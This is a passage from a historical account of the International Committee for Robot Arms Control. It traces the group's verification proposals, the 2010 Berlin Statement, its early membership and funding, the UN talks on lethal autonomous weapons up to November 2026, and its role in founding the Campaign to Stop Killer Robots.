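Altmann did not think definitions were a fatal problem. He told an interviewer in 2010 that states could work out the detailed rules once they understood that limits were in their own interest. In 2013 he proposed a rule for awkward cases, under which states could keep automatic weapons that already existed in 2000, such as torpedoes and close-range ship defences, if the targets were simple to recognise and a human could not react in time. The word "simple" is open to dispute, but arms control treaties often contain words like that. Gubrud (2015),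 writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, also considered definitions less important than preventing the loss of human control.

Verification is harder, as Sparrow had explained before the founders met. Two robots with the same engines, sensors and weapons can have very different abilities if they run different software. Engineers can write and test that software in a simulation, then install it as an update, so other countries may have no weapons test to observe. He concluded that this might be a reason to start arms control early.

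Altmann accepted that inspectors could not rule out a hidden autonomous mode in advance, since an army might turn a remote-controlled drone into an autonomous one by changing a software setting. He proposed checking compliance afterwards, as investigators do with the rule against attacking civilians. Armies would have to record all sensor, communication and control data around every attack and give it to the Red Cross, which would check that a person had made the decision. Asaro had presented this idea in Berlin. Altmann thought states might accept it because they already allow the Red Cross into prisoner-of-war camps and it would not need to see the control software.

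Under the scheme, fear of exposure could deter a government from letting its machines choose targets. The scheme does much less for stability, which was Altmann's main concern. A country facing a rival's drones wants to know before a war whether they can attack on their own, and records of past attacks cannot show that. According to British Pugwash, Altmann said in his London talk of May 2010 that many states, including the United States, might resist the intrusive monitoring his proposals required. He thought the alternative was greater global instability, which is a good reason to seek an agreement but does not make one more likely.

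### From a discussion to a treaty

When his interviewer asked how governments had responded to the founding, Altmann answered, "not many up to now". The discussion the founders wanted took place in May 2014, when 87 countries took part in a four-day meeting of experts in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). It was the first multilateral meeting on autonomous weapons. Asaro and Sharkey spoke there, and Sharkey debated Arkin on whether the weapons could comply with humanitarian law.

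Two days after it closed, Sharkey (2014) announced in *ICRAC celebrates successful fulfillment of its 2009 mission* that the group had fulfilled "the first part" of its mission statement. He reprinted the text only as far as the ban on autonomous systems and omitted the sentence about the decision to kill and the items on remote-controlled, nuclear and space weapons.

The announcement was fair but incomplete. The founders had asked for a discussion and states were now holding one, but few of those states showed any enthusiasm for a ban. By Sharkey's count, five called for one: Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan. France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom were among those that stressed meaningful human control, while the United States preferred the phrase "appropriate" human involvement. The Czech Republic and Israel spoke of the desirability of autonomous weapons.

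The revised text, published in July 2014 as *ICRAC's new mission statement* (Sauer, 2014), called for "a legally binding treaty" to prohibit autonomous weapons in all circumstances, and added testing and production to the list of forbidden activities. The sentence about machines now stood on its own and covered any use of violent force as well as killing. Members asked only for "deliberations and discussions" on regulation and transparency for remote-controlled systems and on bans on robotic space weapons and new kinds of unmanned nuclear weapons. They dropped the item on the threshold of conflict and the words about range and threatening postures.

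In 2026 ICRAC's website still displayed the 2009 text as the mission statement, although the group had since replaced it. The text included an urgent call to begin talks that had by then been going on for twelve years.

The items on remote-controlled, nuclear and space weapons had little place in those talks, because the subject of the 2014 meeting was "lethal autonomous weapons systems". Gubrud reported that the chair had coined the phrase and had assured him that "lethal" was meant to keep the talks out of the debate about cyber weapons, not to exclude robots with Tasers or attacks on vehicles and buildings. It seems nobody had to exclude remote-controlled drones explicitly. Altmann had written in 2013 that the United States, Britain and Israel valued their armed drones too highly to give them up soon. Space weapons had another forum, the UN General Assembly, which had for years been passing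 resolutions against an arms race in space.

### The UN talks up to November 2026

States kept meeting under the CCW, but for years they did not agree to negotiate. After the third year of informal meetings in April 2016, the opinion article *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* offered a ten-point plan for banning "some—if not all" of the weapons. Its position is close to the one Krishnan started with.

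Support for new law grew considerably. On 29 October 2026 a committee of the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons with support from 163 states, according to Stop Killer Robots, the campaign that ICRAC helped to found. At the midpoint of the CCW's review conference the following month, the campaign counted 98 states in favour of a binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But the CCW decides by consensus, so a single objection can block a proposal.

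*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the last night of the conference. At around two in the morning on 21 November, delegates had a draft that committed states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone. The states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" without settling whether it would be legally binding.

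Løvold, a critic of the result, blamed both Russia and the United States. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (Associated Press, in Arab News, 2026) attributed the weaker wording to Russia's opposition and reported that activists criticised both countries. The talks are to continue for two more years.

Sparrow had predicted some of this resistance. He wrote in 2009 that it was probably too early to expect the United States to negotiate, because its lead in robotic weapons was so large. He thought this might change over two or three decades as other countries caught up. His reasoning fits American reluctance fairly well, but it does not explain why Russia, which had no such lead, resisted even the word "negotiate".

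## The Berlin workshop of 2010 and the group's early membership and structure

ICRAC still consisted of its four founders in March 2010, when Altmann told an interviewer that they planned an international workshop in Berlin that September. They wanted to turn the Sheffield text into concrete proposals and hoped that some states would then take the initiative. The founders had no trouble getting invitations to speak, including from armed forces. But most robotics and AI researchers had not taken up the subject, and Altmann hoped the workshop would help change that.

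### Three days in Berlin

The workshop's title was "Arms Control for Robots – Limiting Armed Tele-Operated and Autonomous Systems". The German Foundation for Peace Research (Deutsche Stiftung Friedensforschung) and the Joseph Rowntree Charitable Trust, a British grant-maker, supported it. According to the German foundation's project page, *Arms Control for Robots*, the organisers wanted to take a first systematic look at what arms control for armed robots might involve and how to bring it about.

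The organisers planned to invite most of the scholars, and some of the military researchers and planners, who had written about the ethics, law or security implications of unmanned vehicles. The list also included the Red Cross, some politicians or their staff, and a few non-governmental organisations. The preparatory committee came from physics and peace research, robotics and AI, and philosophy and ethics, the founders' own fields. It had no lawyers, although much of the argument was about law. However, *Robot warfare* (Bowcott, 2010), a preview for the *Guardian*, listed human rights lawyers among the participants, along with military advisers, peace activists and opponents of the arms trade. One speaker, Steve Wright of Leeds Metropolitan University, planned to talk about terrorists acquiring drones.

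Sharkey told the journalist Andrew Gibson that the aim was "to get the ball rolling". He gave a practical reason for discussing remote-controlled and autonomous weapons together: in future, outsiders would not know whether a person was flying a machine, only working its weapons, or doing neither. He already saw this problem with the SGR-A1, a sentry robot that South Korea had deployed.

The workshop took place on 20–22 September 2010. ICRAC's website dates the participants' endorsement of the resulting Berlin Statement to October, which is almost certainly a mistake. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, who both signed the statement, had already posted an extract from it on their blog, Moral Machines, on 25 September, under the title *Call to Establish an Arms Control Regime for Robots* (2010). The *New York Times* also put the meeting in October, judging by an extract that Sauer (2011) posted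 in ICRAC's news archive. ICRAC may have finished collecting signatures or published the final text in October, but it has not explained the date.

### What the Berlin Statement added

In Sheffield the founders had written that machines should not decide to kill people. The Berlin participants extended this principle to decisions to injure or incapacitate someone, to start combat between military units, and to start a war. A robot that chose people to stun would therefore violate the principle even if it never killed anyone.

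The participants also wanted at least one human being to be "personally responsible and legally accountable" for each such decision and its foreseeable consequences. This rule partly answers Sparrow's earlier worry about blame, because a treaty can settle in advance who will take it. The rule does not help much if a machine does something that nobody could have foreseen, and the participants' answer to that problem was to ban the machine.

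Remote-controlled weapons would remain legal, but the participants wanted more limits on them than the founders had proposed in Sheffield. Besides range and payload, states would agree to restrict:

- how many armed remote-controlled vehicles each of them fields, by class and capability;
- how long the vehicles can operate on one mission;
- the development, acquisition and deployment of armed vehicles below a minimum size.

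The limits on mission length and on very small vehicles were not in the Sheffield text. The limit on numbers resembles those in the European treaty that Altmann took as a model, but the participants gave no figures. They also dropped the Sheffield wording about deployments that threaten other states. Dropping that wording weakened the text, because a small fleet on a rival's border can be more dangerous than a large one at home.

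The participants added that using an uncrewed aircraft does not give a state the right to violate another state's sovereignty. They named no country, but American drones were then striking targets in Pakistan.

Unlike the founders, they also allowed for exceptions. A treaty might permit automation that had "long been customary" in weapons and security systems, which would presumably cover the anti-missile guns already on warships. It might also permit automation where there was a compelling case that it was necessary to protect human life from immediate threats. This second exception is rather loose, because a general could argue that a robot that fires without waiting for permission protects the soldiers behind it. The drafters seem to have anticipated something like this, since they urged the world to reject any claim that robots must make their own decisions about violence to defend themselves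 and defeat their opponents. But that doesn't rule out the general's argument, which is about protecting soldiers rather than robots.

The drafters admitted that their principle might make armed robots less effective, particularly against each other, and said they would welcome this. They also called the principle "verifiable", but this was optimistic because an army could easily hide an autonomous mode.

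### The vote and the signatures

A majority of the participants voted for the text. ICRAC acknowledges that others disagreed about its details and about the underlying questions of ethics, policy and political strategy. Some could not vote on or endorse it because of the institutions they worked for. These were probably Red Cross staff and military advisers, but this is a guess. The group has not published the vote count, the total attendance or the names of those who abstained or objected.

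Twenty-one people signed, including all four founders. Ten worked in Germany, five in the United States, four in Britain, and one each in the Netherlands and Australia. Most were academics, including the anthropologist Lucy Suchman of Lancaster University and Frank Sauer of the German armed forces' university in Munich. The *New York Times* reported that government officials were among those at the meeting who called for limits, but no signatory listed a government department as their affiliation. No signatory was based in Russia, China or Israel, whose agreement any treaty would need to be of much use.

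Sharkey openly acknowledged the disagreement in a statement after the meeting, which The Register quoted at length. He said that there had been no consensus on all the issues, but that everyone agreed states must act to prevent the indiscriminate use of armed robots. This was much weaker than the Berlin Statement, and a supporter of autonomous weapons such as Arkin could probably have accepted it.

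The Register published its "fruitcake profs" article on 4 October. The article joked about the founders' other interests, including Sparrow's work on male pregnancy and Asaro's documentary about love machines, but its main claim was that nobody serious was listening. Sharkey had said that "everyone" at the workshop had acknowledged the dangers of these systems, and the writer took this to mean the four founders and a few like-minded guests such as Wright.

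The founders do not seem to have replied. The list of signatories is a partial answer, because it includes 17 other people, among them Armin Krishnan, who had doubted that a ban could succeed. But The Register was nearly right about governments, since Altmann had admitted in March that few had responded. The large disarmament organisations were not interested yet either.

### Who joined

Signing the Berlin Statement did not make anyone a member of ICRAC. Altmann and colleagues wrote that "several participants" joined but gave no names or dates, and no membership list from 2009 to 2012 has been found.

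In December 2011 Sauer was posting ICRAC's news on its website and referred there to "ICRAC's Steve Wright", so both men had probably joined by then. Mark Gubrud, another signatory, published an essay with ICRAC in 2012, which suggests that he was at least close to the group.

ICRAC's list from September 2025 includes only four of the 17 non-founders who signed in Berlin: Sauer, Suchman, the campaigner Samantha Rennie, and Wright, who is listed among those who had died. Wallach, Allen, Krishnan and Gubrud are not on it. They may have joined and left, or never joined. The list also includes Richard Moyes and Thomas Nash, who founded the disarmament group Article 36, but it gives no joining dates.

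It is also unclear how the group admitted members in its first years. ICRAC's website describes the Sheffield mission statement as "endorsed by all ICRAC members", so agreement with it may have been a condition of joining. The group now has a membership secretary, which suggests it has some admissions procedure.

### Offices, money and legal form

Sharkey chaired ICRAC for part of its history and is now emeritus chair, but the surviving records do not show when he took office or whether he was elected. University of Miami School of Law's *Speakers & Authors*, written while Asaro was still an assistant professor, calls him "co-director". By February 2020 he was vice-chair, according to the Carnegie Council. The founders may well have paid little attention to titles at first.

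By 2026 ICRAC had a clearer structure. It listed Asaro as chair and Altmann, Suchman and Elke Schwarz of Queen Mary University of London as vice-chairs, along with secretaries for membership and information technology. Three of the four founders still held a title. Sparrow, the fourth, was still listed as a member in 2025 but held no office.

ICRAC calls itself a non-governmental organisation. The term describes what the group does, but does not mean that it had registered as a charity or company in any country, and no registration from its early years has surfaced. Wallach and Allen (2011) reported that the group moved its website to a British address that April, but this is not evidence of registration, because anyone can buy a British web address.

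The only documented funding from this period is the support for the Berlin workshop, and the amounts are not public. The German foundation's page lists D. Suter, a professor at Altmann's university in Dortmund, under the project's title. The university may have handled the grant because ICRAC could not, though it is also normal for a professor to apply on a colleague's behalf. The same foundation separately funded 18 months of Altmann's research on armed unmanned systems. Neither grant shows that ICRAC had an office, paid staff or a regular income.

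ICRAC had much less money than the campaign it later helped to found. The University of Sheffield reports that a Geneva-based group of anonymous donors provided nearly all of the campaign's funding, $1.3 million in the 2019–2020 financial year. Sharkey helped to persuade donors, but the money went to the campaign rather than to ICRAC.

### The established organisations

Moyes had campaigned against landmines and cluster bombs, and he was interested in autonomous weapons before ICRAC existed. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen (2019), in *Targeting Lethal Weapons*, report that he raised the idea of a ban in March 2008 but found little support within his organisation, then called Landmine Action. He contacted ICRAC's founders early in their work and discussed their concerns with other groups. In 2011 he and Nash set up Article 36, partly so that they could work on any weapon they chose. On 5 March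 2012 Article 36 became the first established disarmament group to call publicly for a ban on autonomous weapons.

Human Rights Watch, a far larger organisation, had approached ICRAC the month before to discuss how autonomous weapons related to humanitarian law. That October it hosted a meeting in New York where participants decided to form a coalition. Mary Wareham, in *Passing the Baton*, recalls that her employer, Human Rights Watch, invited a dozen activists from a handful of organisations. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Campaigners Kit* (2020) lists Human Rights Watch and ICRAC among the seven founding organisations.

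Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen instead date the meeting to 17 November and do not list ICRAC among the seven groups. They are probably wrong, because the founders and Wareham both give October, and the founders explicitly include ICRAC.

The political scientist Charli Carpenter had been following the issue since 2007, before the big organisations changed their minds about it. In an abstract she shared in Duck of Minerva's *On Why There is No International Law Against Using Very Large Rocks in Battle*, she argued that a few well-connected organisations largely decide which weapons campaigners take up. She gave autonomous weapons as one example of a neglected issue. When she asked leading disarmament campaigners about them in 2009, one replied, "You don't need a norm for science fiction."

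In a later post on Duck of Minerva previewing her book *"Lost" Causes*, she dated the change to late 2011, when Jakob Kellenberger, the president of the Red Cross, raised the ethical issues in a speech. Human Rights Watch then published *Losing Humanity*, its report calling for a ban, in November 2012. Within a month, nine well-known organisations had joined the new campaign's steering committee. On this account, the founders needed a powerful sponsor as well as persistence.

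Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen think that Carpenter gives the powerful sponsors too much credit. They point out that Kellenberger's speech was hardly a call for action, since he also said that such weapons might cause fewer civilian casualties. Wareham told them that the issue first appeared at Human Rights Watch in an internal planning memo of October 2011, which circulated for about a year "with no particular urgency". They argue that Human Rights Watch acted when it did because it did not want others to define the issue, and Article 36 had already taken it up. Many of the people involved had worked together against landmines and cluster bombs, and were looking for a new cause that suited their skills.

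The founders' dates count somewhat against this theory. If Human Rights Watch contacted ICRAC in February 2012, it was interested before Article 36 made its call in March. It might have heard what Article 36 was planning, but nobody has shown that it did. The memo also appeared only a month after Kellenberger's speech, which fits Carpenter's account rather well. However, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen better explain why the new campaign looked so much like the old ones. By their count, seven of the eight organisations on its first steering committee, all except ICRAC, had close ties to the landmine campaign.

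The Berlin Statement called for a prohibition on autonomous weapons two years before *Losing Humanity*, so they are also mistaken in claiming that ICRAC wanted regulation while Human Rights Watch wanted a ban. The two groups differed over everything else ICRAC's founders wanted. "We don't do arms control," Wareham told them, explaining that her organisation did "humanitarian disarmament", which is about protecting civilians. Altmann also wanted to protect civilians, and he said in 2010 that remote-controlled attacks were already killing many of them. But he thought it at least as important to make war less likely, and for that he wanted arms control.

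Carpenter approved of the narrower approach. Writing on Duck of Minerva the day the report came out, she observed that campaigners had previously confused autonomous weapons with drones, and that Human Rights Watch had separated them and concentrated on the argument most likely to persuade lawyers and armies. A reader called Mark objected in the comments that this was a weak foundation, because humanitarian law does not require armies to minimise civilian deaths and the campaign would get stuck in debates about the limits of AI. Carpenter replied that campaigners often choose the part of an argument that works best on a particular audience. She was probably right about how to build a coalition, but Mark's warning looks stronger as AI improves.

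The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in London on 23 April 2013. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen credit the launch to Sharkey and Wareham. They also report that Jody Williams, who won the Nobel Peace Prize for her work against landmines, coined the term "killer robots", although Sparrow had used it as the title of his 2007 paper. The campaign wanted a treaty against fully autonomous weapons only. It did not take up remote-controlled drones, nuclear robots or space weapons, which remained on ICRAC's agenda.
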